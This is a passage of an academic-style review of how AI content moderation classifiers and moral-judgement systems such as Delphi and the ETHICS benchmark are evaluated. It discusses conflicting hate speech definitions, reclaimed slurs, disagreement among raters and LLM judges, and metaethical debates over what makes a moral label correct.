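Researchers also define hate speech differently. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares the definitions behind four hate speech datasets. One definition, used for a dataset of texts written to fool classifiers, excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. Another, used for a dataset of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments, includes hostility based on any innate characteristic. "Men are worthless" could therefore be hateful under the second definition but not the first.

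Paschalides and colleagues trained a small language model on the social media comments and measured its macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to hateful and harmless texts, where 1 is perfect. The model scored about 0.8 on new comments from the same dataset and 0.43 on the texts written to fool classifiers. They caution that the datasets also differ in their language and annotators, so the definitions explain only some of this drop.

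### Three questions behind one accuracy figure

The reported accuracy of a platform's classifier may not show whether the classifier follows the platform's policy, whether the policy serves its purpose, or whether that purpose is legitimate.

Suppose a forum for gay men bans a homophobic slur so that members will feel welcome, and its classifier removes every post containing the word. The classifier has perfect rule fidelity, with 100% accuracy against the written policy. But many members use the word affectionately, and if they leave because the forum keeps deleting their posts, the policy defeats its purpose. Now suppose the owners' real aim was to make the forum look less gay before selling it. The classifier would be just as accurate, and the policy might serve that purpose very well, but the purpose is hard to defend.

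The forum could instead ask its members to supply the reference labels. If accuracy then fell to 60%, the forum could not tell from that figure whether the classifier had misapplied a good policy or correctly applied a bad one.

International law separates these questions fairly well. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, use Article 19 of the same treaty as a standard for moderation. Under that article, a restriction on speech must pass three separate tests. It must be "provided by law", it must serve one of a few listed aims, such as protecting other people's rights or public order, and it must be "necessary" for that aim. The treaty primarily binds states rather than companies, but a platform can ask the same questions about its own rules.

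Engineers can test whether a system follows a policy. Finding out whether the policy works requires studying what happens to users, for example whether fewer of them leave. Whether the policy's purpose is legitimate is a moral and political question that no test of the classifier can answer.

### An audit of reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or affection. Chance and Chang tested whether AI systems can tell this use from a derogatory one. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post, and the majority's answer became the reference label. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

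The audit covered four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four systems designed for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard). It also included Perspective API, an older Google tool that many platforms have used.

The systems agreed poorly with the community, with kappa ranging from -0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs combined. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, kappa was negative for nearly every system and 0.04 at best, though with only 100 posts per slur, small negative values are hard to distinguish from chance. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been correct about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after receiving extra instructions.

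The models were nevertheless very consistent. Chance and Chang ran them three times on the same posts, and the models gave almost identical explanations each time. Three of the models showed no measurable variation.

The systems' policies help explain the errors. Llama Guard 3's policy prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of personal characteristics. Chance and Chang argue that a reclaimed slur does neither, so the system broke its own policy when it flagged such posts, as it often did. ShieldGemma's policy mentions racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A system that flags an affectionate slur might be following that policy, in which case the policy needs changing. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its documentation does not define hate speech, and its developers designed it mainly to screen requests to chatbots. Its result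 is a good reason not to use it on a social network, but is little evidence of how faithfully it follows rules.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt. This improved results for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models also began to repeat words from the definitions in their explanations, whichever label they chose. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement that reclaimed language was allowed, and the model did better largely because it became less likely to flag any post, including derogatory ones.

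The new prompt also told the models to assume that the writer belonged to the group in question, an instruction that the human annotators had received but the original prompt had left out. Some of the original disagreement may therefore have come from missing information rather than poor judgement, and the definitions may not account for all of the improvements. The general-purpose models date from 2024 or earlier, so the best current models might do better.

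### Whether models follow the definition they receive

An LLM has already been trained on many uses of the word "toxic" before it receives a platform's definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested how much this matters using nine models and five datasets from social media, gaming, news comments and forums. The models classified posts first with only the name of the category, then with definitions, examples or both.

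The correct definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across the prompts, extra instructions and examples corrected just 34.8% of the models' original mistakes. They corrected 20.8% of the wrong answers in which a model had reported more than 90% confidence.

Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how closely the explanation matched each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets. This fits the idea that models partly rely on a concept they learned in training, although the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

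The definitions did affect how the models labeled posts, however. When the researchers substituted a narrow definition of hate speech from another dataset, the share of posts flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With a broad definition of toxicity in gaming, it was 13 points too high. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so a platform could not tell from the confidence scores that it had given a model the wrong definition.

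Some of the persistent "mistakes" may not have been mistakes, because the researchers scored the models against human annotators' labels, and annotators do not always follow the written definition. One of the wrong definitions produced slightly higher accuracy than the correct ones, 82.6% against 82.0%. A model that does not change its answer could be ignoring the definition or following it more closely than the annotators did.

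Paschalides and colleagues found similarly mixed results with newer systems. Supplying a dataset's definition changed up to 28% of a model's answers, but agreement with the dataset's labels improved significantly in only 8 of 28 comparisons. It declined significantly in another 8, and the remaining 12 were inconclusive. Even CoPE, which was trained to apply user-supplied policies, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets.

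This test did not include the commercial LLMs, which always received the definition. One of them, GPT-6 Sol, had a macro-F1 of 0.976 on HateCheck, a set of texts that researchers constructed to test particular rules, such as not flagging someone who quotes hate speech to condemn it. On the comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, it scored 0.682. The most capable models can apparently apply a clear definition to clear cases. When a model disagrees with the label on an ordinary comment, it is much harder to tell whether the model, the definition or the label is at fault.

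One way to separate these possibilities is to keep the post the same and change the criterion. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models three criteria, one at a time:

- appearance, which makes a text unsafe if it contains strongly offensive language;
- intention, which makes it unsafe if the writer endorses harm;
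- demonstration, which makes it unsafe if it contains usable instructions or detail that someone could imitate.

A model can look fairly accurate even if its labels don't depend on the criterion. Suppose one post is unsafe under both the intention and demonstration criteria, another only under intention, and a third only under demonstration. A model that labels all three unsafe is right about two of the three posts under each criterion, but it is right under both criteria for only one post.

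Zhang and colleagues therefore counted how often a model was right under both criteria when the two required different answers. The table shows their results for ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. The first column of figures shows accuracy on the dataset's usual labels, which combine several kinds of harm.

| Model | Accuracy on the usual labels | Both verdicts right when intention and demonstration differ |
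|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 15% |

A coin toss for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time. The models did worse because they often gave the same verdict under both criteria. For example, one user asked, "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" The question expresses a harmful intention but contains no instructions, yet Llama called it unsafe under both criteria. On the other three datasets, the models got both verdicts right between 22% and 53% of the time.

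In this study, GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as offensive words and step-by-step detail, and fixed rules turned the scores into reference labels. When five people checked 200 of the texts, their majority verdict matched the reference label 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Some of the models' apparent failures are therefore probably errors in the labels, but such errors are unlikely to explain results as low as 6%.

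Zhang and colleagues do not ask whether a platform should adopt any of these criteria. They note that an adults-only site may reasonably allow sexual content that other sites ban. A good moderation system would have to apply either rule when asked.

### Disagreement among moderators and systems

Human moderators also disagree about how to apply a policy. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied five years of moderation records from 24 Reddit communities, where volunteers and their bots enforce the rules. In about one case in seven, one moderator approved a comment and another removed it.

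Bots took part in almost half of these disputes. Many bots search for listed words, and one removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95% of the time, whereas human moderators who acted first approved it 69% of the time.

The one-in-seven figure is an uncertain measure of how much people disagree. It includes corrections of bots' obvious mistakes, which makes it too high. But the records contain only about 1.15 actions per comment, so most comments never got a second opinion, and any disagreement about them was not recorded. The communities had also chosen to publish their records and were mostly political or controversial, so they may not be typical of Reddit.

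Alipour and colleagues then gave six LLMs a balanced sample of approved and removed comments, along with each community's description and rules. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on comments that human moderators had not disputed and 0.51, barely better than guessing, on comments that had divided them. The models did not see the surrounding conversation, which may have hurt their performance. The reference label was also just the last action anyone took, which was not necessarily correct. Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision did have 51 days more experience on average, which is some reason to trust them.

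When a platform buys a moderation system, it also gets that system's standards. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. They supplied no definition of hate speech, to see what standard each system would apply by default. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service.

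Different scores do not always lead to different decisions, because platforms can set different cut-offs, but the systems also differed in which groups they protected most. On average, OpenAI's moderation service scored attacks on "woke people" lower than DeepSeek V3 did (0.42 against 0.65) but scored attacks on Christians higher (0.81 against 0.71). According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Newer versions may behave differently, which a platform would need to check.

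An earlier experiment found large differences even between copies of the same system. In 2024, Gomez and colleagues repeatedly trained language models to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values. The versions were about equally accurate, but roughly 30% of texts could receive either label depending on the seed, including some that human annotators had labeled unanimously. A platform would use only one version, which would give the same answer every time, so users could not discover by testing it that a different seed would have spared their posts. Platforms that use a ready-made LLM don't choose a training seed, but they still choose a model and a prompt.

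High agreement can also come from a shared point of view. For *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had LLMs classify posts while playing characters with different politics. They had each model answer a political questionnaire in character and kept the characters with the most extreme results. Playing a character hardly affected accuracy on general hate speech. For example, Qwen2.5 32B was right 80.8% of the time without a character and 81.3% on average with one.

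The characters' politics mattered much more for 688 posts that attack political groups and that the dataset labels as hateful. When Llama 3.1 70B played the characters, the average kappa was 0.58 between two characters with similar politics and 0.41 between two with different politics. Left-wing characters flagged 70% of attacks on liberals, while right-wing characters flagged 51%. For attacks on right-wingers, left-wing characters flagged 63% and right-wing characters flagged 76%.

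These figures show how a platform could raise its measured agreement by recruiting moderators who think alike, without making its labels any more accurate. The characters were extreme and fictional, so real conservatives or socialists might moderate differently.

### The case for uniform rules

People who post online have good reasons to want uniform rules, even imperfect ones. If two people post the same joke and a platform deletes only one of the posts, it has treated the person whose post it deleted unfairly, whether or not the joke was hateful. Uniform rules also limit favouritism, because a moderator who must apply the same test to every insult has less room to excuse insults aimed at a political party they oppose.

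Rules also give people notice of what is allowed. Gomez and colleagues compare a moderation system that depends on a random seed to a judge who decides cases by coin flip. Even if that judge were right as often as others, nobody could know in advance what the law allowed them to do. With a published rule, a support group for abuse victims can find out whether its members may quote threats they received, and choose another platform if not. Fasching and Lelkes argue that unpredictable decisions make moderation look arbitrary and undermine its legitimacy.

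A simple rule can be the fairest option even when everyone knows it gets some cases wrong. One example is a ban on a slur regardless of who uses it. Moderators usually cannot verify whether a writer belongs to the targeted group, and a harasser can easily claim to. If moderators judge each case, they will probably believe some people and not others for poor reasons. A flat ban avoids this, and because its drawbacks are obvious, people who object to it know exactly what to campaign against.

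These are strong arguments for applying a published rule uniformly, but weaker arguments for a system that is merely consistent. If a model applies a concept of toxicity from its training instead of the platform's policy, it may treat everyone alike, but people who read the policy will still not know what they may say. Even if the model follows the policy, users are not fully informed if its cut-off is secret. OpenAI publishes its categories, for example, but Chance and Chang point out that users cannot see where the line between acceptable and unacceptable scores falls.

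A platform could explain its decisions better by splitting its definition into separate questions, such as whether a post is abusive and whether it targets someone's identity. The answers would show a user which part of the rule the post had broken, according to the system. When Paschalides and colleagues tried this on three datasets, it significantly improved classification in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened it in 11. The separate answers can also be wrong, so they are more useful for helping a user challenge the decision than for proving it correct.

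Equal treatment also depends on which cases count as the same. A flat ban on a slur treats every use of the word alike, but if the people who have reclaimed the word use it most, the ban mostly silences them. They can reasonably say that an affectionate greeting and an insult are different acts, even when the words match. A platform could write a uniform rule that considers the speaker's identity, but to enforce it, it would need to know users' race or sexuality, which many would rather not disclose.

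## Labels of right and wrong

A platform can defend the label "hateful" by pointing to its written policy. No comparable standard settles whether an act is wrong, yet developers have built systems that put moral labels on acts, and researchers score those systems for accuracy. The meaning of a score depends on whether the labels are descriptions of what a text expresses, predictions of what a group of people would say, or claims about what is wrong.

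Suppose a historian trains a language model on letters and newspapers by white Southerners from the 1850s, then gives it this sentence: "Whoever hides a runaway slave robs his neighbour and betrays his own people." The model might support three claims:

- The sentence appeals to property and loyalty. Any careful reader can confirm this from the words.
- Most white Southerners of the time would have called it wrong to hide a runaway slave. The historian can check this against diaries, court records and votes.
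- It was wrong to hide a runaway slave.

The claims about the text and about white Southerners may well be accurate, but the moral claim is false, no matter how many letters the model learns from. People can easily miss the difference because the word "wrong" can express either a prediction of opinion or a moral verdict.

### How the ETHICS dataset got its answers

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing language models on morality. It covers justice, virtue, duty, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes something they did, and the model has to classify whether it was clearly wrong.

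The researchers paid English-speaking crowdworkers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain to write short scenarios, in some of which the narrator does something clearly wrong. Five other workers then labelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of them agreed. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of voters agreed. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed posts that were highly political or sexual. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, also excludes examples that divided its raters.

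Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose clear cases rather than dilemmas for their dataset. It labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

The four-out-of-five rule is a fairly loose filter on its own. If the public is evenly split about a scenario, at least four of five randomly chosen people will give the same answer about 38% of the time. If 90% of the public agree, this happens about 92% of the time. The rule therefore makes agreed cases more common but leaves some disputed ones, and the ban on divisive topics probably removes many of those.

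Filtering out divisive questions changes what an accuracy score measures. Suppose that nearly everyone agrees on the answers to 700 of 1,000 everyday moral questions, and the other 300 divide people. A model that matches the majority answer on 95% of the agreed questions and half of the divisive ones would be about 82% accurate on the full set, but 95% accurate if the divisive questions were left out.

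A high score on the commonsense part of ETHICS shows that a model can predict what English-speaking crowdworkers and Reddit users say about cases on which they mostly agree. Hendrycks and colleagues partly describe the benchmark this way. Their abstract refers to predicting "widespread moral judgments", and for the parts on justice and duty they asked GPT-3 whether "most people" would find a statement reasonable. But elsewhere they present the commonsense part as a test of knowledge about what should be, as opposed to what is.

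The researchers also had workers in India relabel the short test scenarios. The Indian majority matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time, and they suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. This suggests that the labels are not specific to three countries. But the scenarios had already passed a filter for agreement, so the result provides little evidence about how often Indians and Americans would agree on questions that divide Americans.

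The names of the parts can mislead too. For the utilitarian part, workers ranked events by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. For example, biting into a sour apple is more pleasant than biting into a laundry detergent capsule. But utilitarians hold that people should bring about the greatest well-being for everyone, which often means weighing one person's loss against another's gain. A model could therefore rank every pair of events correctly without being able to tell what a utilitarian would do.

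*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) points out that established datasets record what people believe, but no dataset systematically records which principles a given moral theory endorses and how they apply. Even benchmarks that only test whether a model can apply a particular theory therefore each supply their own version of it, which makes scores hard to compare.

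### Delphi and its critics

Delphi was a language model that gave moral verdicts on situations people typed into a public website. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements assembled from existing datasets, including part of ETHICS. Delphi answered that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was wrong.

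The researchers wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes the same figure as how often Delphi's predictions "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers". This description is much better because it identifies the criterion.

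Even the new wording may be too generous. In the earlier version, three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible. A majority of the three accepted 91.2% of its free-form answers and 94.3% of its answers to yes-or-no questions, which average about 92.8%. If the headline figure comes from this test, it measures how often people accepted an answer after seeing it, and they may accept answers they would not have given themselves. Delphi outscored GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the test, but those models are now obsolete and, unlike Delphi, had no special training on these datasets.

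Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project, partly because of its data. Delphi's response to drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy, "it's bad", was health advice. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee both for someone who is pregnant and for someone who is Mormon, although the first is a medical matter and the second a religious rule.

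Their main objection is that a system that issues moral judgements cannot be merely descriptive, whatever its makers intend. A pollster reports that 70% of respondents disapprove of an act, but Delphi simply output "it's wrong". A system that must choose one label also has to discard an opinion when half of the raters approve of an act and half condemn it, whereas a survey can report both.

Delphi's makers could have avoided part of this objection by changing the output to something like "most American crowdworkers would call this rude". That would not have fully satisfied Talat and colleagues, who also doubt that average opinion is a good guide to ethics. They contrast moral questions with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. They argue that morality has no single answer that can be checked, as the ox's weight could be. They add that in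 some parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and that a model could learn these prejudices from a survey of local opinion.

Someone who believes in moral facts would say that a moral question has a correct answer, just as the ox has a true weight. They would still have reason to distrust the average judgment, because averaging does not remove a prejudice that the judges share.

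Talat and colleagues also argue that moral views improve through debate and dissent, which a fixed model of past opinions does not allow. They call deriving verdicts from existing judgements "populism without democracy", since it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a vote or a chance to object. It is also unclear who would answer for a bad verdict, because no single crowdworker holds the view the model produces.

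In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues now say that they built Delphi to predict the moral judgements of US participants, and that mostly educated, white Americans supplied those judgements. They do not necessarily endorse the judgements, and they say Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority on how to live. They also report that Delphi failed to predict some opinions outside the United States. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there consider it unclean. It sometimes failed to predict American opinion as well. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, an early version called it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children.

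Jiang and colleagues still defend learning from examples because, they argue, researchers who start from general principles have to rely more on their own values. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 studying many people's judgements of particular cases to find the principles behind them. Rawls later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can also correct popular judgements. Jiang and colleagues regard Delphi as a start from only one end, that of people's judgements.

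Delphi's developers tested it for social bias with about 8,000 statements that combined rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement as an error, and the error rate was 1.3%. It fell to 0.2% when they changed "have the right" to "should have the right". Some of the original errors might therefore have been accurate reports that a group lacks a right in practice.

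In this test, the researchers took the correct answers from a declaration of human rights rather than from crowdworkers. The choice is reasonable, but it supports Talat and colleagues' view that matching public opinion is not enough. The researchers also built a hybrid version of Delphi that used ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Its accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged questions that the original had got wrong, and fell by 2.0% on the ordinary crowdsourced judgements. If the rules improved Delphi's moral verdicts, its agreement with crowdworkers fell as those verdicts got better.

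### Testing reasons as well as verdicts

More recent research examines whether a model reaches acceptable verdicts for good reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The distinction comes from a research roadmap by Haas and colleagues, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties in testing competence. First, a model may reproduce patterns from its training text that only look like moral reasoning. Second, a moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, mixed with irrelevant ones. Third, a model may argue from incompatible moral outlooks from one answer to the next.

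Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most tests are too easy because the morally important features of their scenarios already stand out. They scored answers on whether the model identified the relevant features, weighed them, gave moral reasons for them, reached a coherent judgement, and recognised when it needed more information. They compared six leading models with non-expert humans and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the non-experts on standard scenarios, but worse when the researchers hid the relevant features among irrelevant details.

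This is a serious concern for tests like ETHICS, whose scenarios are often only a sentence or two long. In ordinary use, a model has to notice moral problems without having them singled out, such as when a user's long question about a family budget also reveals that they are hiding an elderly parent's money.

Scoring a model's reasons does not remove the problem of the criterion, because someone has to decide which reasons are good. Kilov and colleagues use the work of ethicists as their baseline. Ethicists are likely to notice considerations that crowdworkers miss, but two ethicists can agree that a promise matters and disagree about whether it outweighs a friend's safety. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes to avoid a human baseline by testing whether a model meets certain structural conditions for coherent moral judgement. This test could reveal that a model has no stable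 view, but it could not show that a stable view is right, since a defender of slavery can also be coherent.

### What would make a moral label correct?

Suppose 95 of 100 raters say it is wrong to read a partner's private messages. Whether their agreement supports the label "wrong" depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. The table compares four views.

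| View | When "wrong" is the correct label | What the raters' agreement could be evidence of | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | When the act is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of it | That the act is wrong, if the raters are good at detecting wrongness | That the raters are good at detecting it |
| Constructivism | When principles that people would accept under a suitable procedure of reasoning forbid the act | What that procedure would produce, if the raters reasoned much as it requires | That they did reason in that way |
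| Relativism | When the standards of the relevant society forbid the act | What that society's standards are, if the raters represent it | What any other society's standards are |
| Expressivism | "Wrong" expresses an attitude against the act, so calling the label correct means sharing that attitude | That the raters share the attitude | That anyone else ought to share it |

Realists can treat raters as something like witnesses. Many witnesses are better than one if each had a clear view, but not if they all heard the story from the same person. Realists who accept Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity face a further difficulty, because it requires differences in the thing measured to cause differences in the results. Some realists think that moral facts explain some of people's beliefs, for instance that the injustice of slavery helped to cause opposition to it, while others think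 that moral facts cause nothing. If the latter are right, even a moral classifier that was never mistaken would not be valid by that definition.

Constructivists care most about how the raters reached their answers. In Rawls's best-known procedure, people choose principles of justice without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or what talents and beliefs they will have. A crowdworker who labels a one-sentence scenario knows all of this about themselves and may spend only seconds on it. Their label is good evidence of current opinion but weak evidence of what Rawls's procedure would produce.

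Of the four views, relativism is the most favorable to systems like Delphi, because it makes a moral question almost a question about a population. The two can still differ, since a society may have standards that most of its members apply badly, such as a rule against cruelty that people fail to extend to farm animals. A developer also has to decide which society is relevant when an American company's model answers a question from a user in Vietnam.

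Modern expressivists usually say that moral claims can be true or mistaken, although expressivism may seem to rule this out. In their view, saying "it is true that torture is wrong" is another way of condemning torture. On this view, someone who calls a classifier's moral labels correct is taking a moral position, which is more than reporting an agreement statistic.

### Do moral benchmarks need a ground truth?

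LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, conclude that it is impossible to build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. Their main argument has roughly these steps:

1. A benchmark needs a ground truth, meaning correct answers against which to compare a model's outputs.
2. For a moral benchmark, the ground truth would have to consist of objective moral facts that people can know.
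3. Experts dispute whether there are any such facts. Emotivists, for example, regard moral claims as expressions of feeling, and error theorists regard all moral claims as false.
4. Researchers who build a moral benchmark are therefore taking a contested claim for granted.

The argument supports a warning about moral benchmarks better than the conclusion that they are impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni say they are not trying to establish whether moral realism is true. If realism is merely contested, a moral benchmark may or may not have a ground truth.

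The second premise is also too strong. Constructivists and relativists think moral claims can be correct, although neither group thinks these claims describe facts independent of all human reasoning and standards. More generally, people can agree on an answer without agreeing on what makes it true. Philosophers of mathematics disagree about whether numbers exist independently of people, but they would all mark the same sums as correct.

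A defender of LaCroix and Luccioni could answer that mathematicians have a shared method of proof, while moral philosophers have no method as decisive. This reply is good for divisive questions such as capital punishment, but weak for kicking a dog for fun, which realists and expressivists alike condemn. Researchers could reasonably use a benchmark limited to such clear cases to catch a model with terrible moral judgement. They could not use it to rank two models that both pass, because the models may differ only on the questions it leaves out.

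LaCroix and Luccioni make a separate objection to tests based on moral dilemmas. Their main target is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They point out that the responses show what people say they prefer, and that inferring what a car ought to do directly from this is a fallacy. They add that dilemmas have no right answer by design. This is less certain, because a utilitarian would say it is right to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In any case, the objection does not apply to ETHICS, whose makers tried to leave dilemmas out.

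Their last argument is that a benchmark would fail even if there were moral facts, because no dataset can cover the world's endless rare situations. This is true, but it is also true of tests for driving or medicine. It limits what anyone can infer from a good score, and the limit matters more when mistakes can hurt people. It does not show that the test's questions lack correct answers.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because people then naturally ask whose values a system follows. This would make it clearer that many benchmarks measure opinion. But a company still has to decide whose values its system should follow, which is a moral question that a survey of values can't answer alone.

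### When almost everyone agreed

In ancient Greece and Rome, slavery lasted for many centuries, and surviving writers rarely proposed abolishing it. If someone had asked free Athenians whether it was wrong to own a slave, nearly all would probably have said no, and so would their grandchildren. A model trained on their answers could have predicted new answers from the same population very accurately. Almost everyone now thinks those Athenians were badly mistaken.

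Talat and colleagues argue that future generations may look back on some present judgements as we now look back on past judgements about slavery. They quote John Stuart Mill, who wrote that people could escape some universal beliefs of their age only by "an extraordinary effort of genius and courage".

Realists can say that the Athenians shared an error about slavery. Constructivists can say that the Athenians' agreement did not come from a fair procedure, because it left out enslaved people. Expressivists can condemn Athenian slavery as strongly as anyone. Relativists have the most trouble, since they seem committed to saying that "not wrong" was the correct label by Athenian standards. They can add that it is incorrect by modern standards, but then they have to explain why the change was an improvement.

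The Athenians' agreement had visible defects, so this case does not show that agreement is worthless. The raters benefited from slavery and had grown up with it, and the people who knew most about being enslaved had no say. Even then, some people dissented. Aristotle mentions those who thought slavery contrary to nature, although he defended it for people he considered slaves by nature.

Agreement is much more trustworthy when people judge carefully, know the relevant facts, have nothing to gain and reach their views independently. In 1951, Rawls called for competent judges and considered judgements of roughly this kind. Jiang and colleagues cite research in comparative law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between people's moral systems. If societies that had little contact with each other all condemn some act, a shared upbringing is a less likely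 explanation for their agreement.

Critics of slavery also relied on moral judgements that its defenders already accepted, such as the judgement that taking children from their parents is wrong. A critic who gave no weight to any shared judgement would have had little to argue from.

A sceptic can reply that evolution might have given people everywhere similar moral feelings, whether or not those feelings are correct. The strength of even independent agreement as evidence therefore depends on what best explains it. It still seems reasonable to count considered agreement as some evidence, particularly when it survives criticism from the people a practice affects. The agreement behind most moral datasets is weaker evidence because it comes from raters with similar backgrounds judging short scenarios.

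### "Harmful" in training chatbots

Developers rarely train a chatbot to label acts as right or wrong, but they often rely on people or models to judge which of its replies are harmful. "Harmful" is a thick term, meaning it both describes an effect and criticises it. Suppose someone who injects heroin asks a chatbot how to avoid infection, and the chatbot explains how to use clean equipment. One rater might call the reply harmful because it assists drug use, while another might call it safe because it prevents disease.

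The raters' labels could answer a question about the text (does the reply contain instructions for injecting drugs?), a question about opinion (would most raters call it harmful?) or a moral question (should the chatbot have refused?). Unlike "wrong", "harmful" also raises a question about consequences, which is whether such replies lead to more or fewer infections and deaths. Health researchers could investigate that, and a vote among raters would be a poor substitute for their research.

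Developers often train a chatbot by having raters compare pairs of replies, training a preference model to predict which reply the raters prefer, and then training the chatbot to produce replies that the model scores highly. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) notes that datasets for testing preference models typically record only which reply the majority chose. A vote of 51 to 49 then produces the same label as a vote of 99 to 1.

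A majority label can also hide a disagreement between groups. Suppose that 100 people rate a reply, and 20 of them belong to a religious minority that the reply mentions. If 16 of those 20 and 20 of the other 80 call the reply unsafe, that is only 36 out of 100, so the majority label is "safe" even though four out of five raters in the minority disagreed.

Lora Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset (2023) to make such differences visible. It contains many people's individual safety ratings of each of several hundred chatbot conversations, along with each rater's age, gender and ethnicity. Researchers can therefore examine how ratings vary between groups instead of treating every departure from the majority as a mistake. A difference between groups does not show which group is right. People in the minority might recognise an insult that others miss, or they might object to a reply that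 is accurate and useful.

Developers increasingly replace human raters with LLM judges, which may hide disagreement further. Radharapu and colleagues tested five models on questions that divide people. These included 100 personal stories on which human opinion was evenly split and 43 moral dilemmas on which no more than 70% of people gave the same answer. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions directly and could choose "debatable". They were much more likely to prefer one side when they judged short arguments for each, even though they could choose a tie.

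The judges may have favoured the better argument rather than a moral position, since they gave considerable weight to the quality of reasoning and presentation. When the researchers replaced the arguments with one-word answers, GPT-4o became extremely neutral, which fits that explanation. But a developer who trained a chatbot on the judges' preferences would still reward one side of a question that divides people, and the chatbot could learn to take that side.

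## How consistent use at scale can entrench an arbitrary boundary

A chatbot that has learned to take one side of a disputed question will tend to take it with every user who raises that question. Hiring software, diagnostic aids and moderation systems spread their boundaries in a similar way, and critics worry that this can make a doubtful boundary permanent. The worry amounts to the following argument:

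1. An AI system applies a contested category consistently.
2. Nobody has shown that the system's boundary is valid for the purposes people use it for.
3. When many institutions rely on the same system, they lose the variation between assessors that used to limit the harm of a bad boundary or expose it.
4. Other practices come to depend on the system's labels.
5. So the boundary becomes harder to notice, contest or change.

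The conclusion is about entrenchment, which can happen even if nobody believes the boundary is correct. The four premises are factual claims that may hold for some systems but not others.

### Consistency within one system and across several

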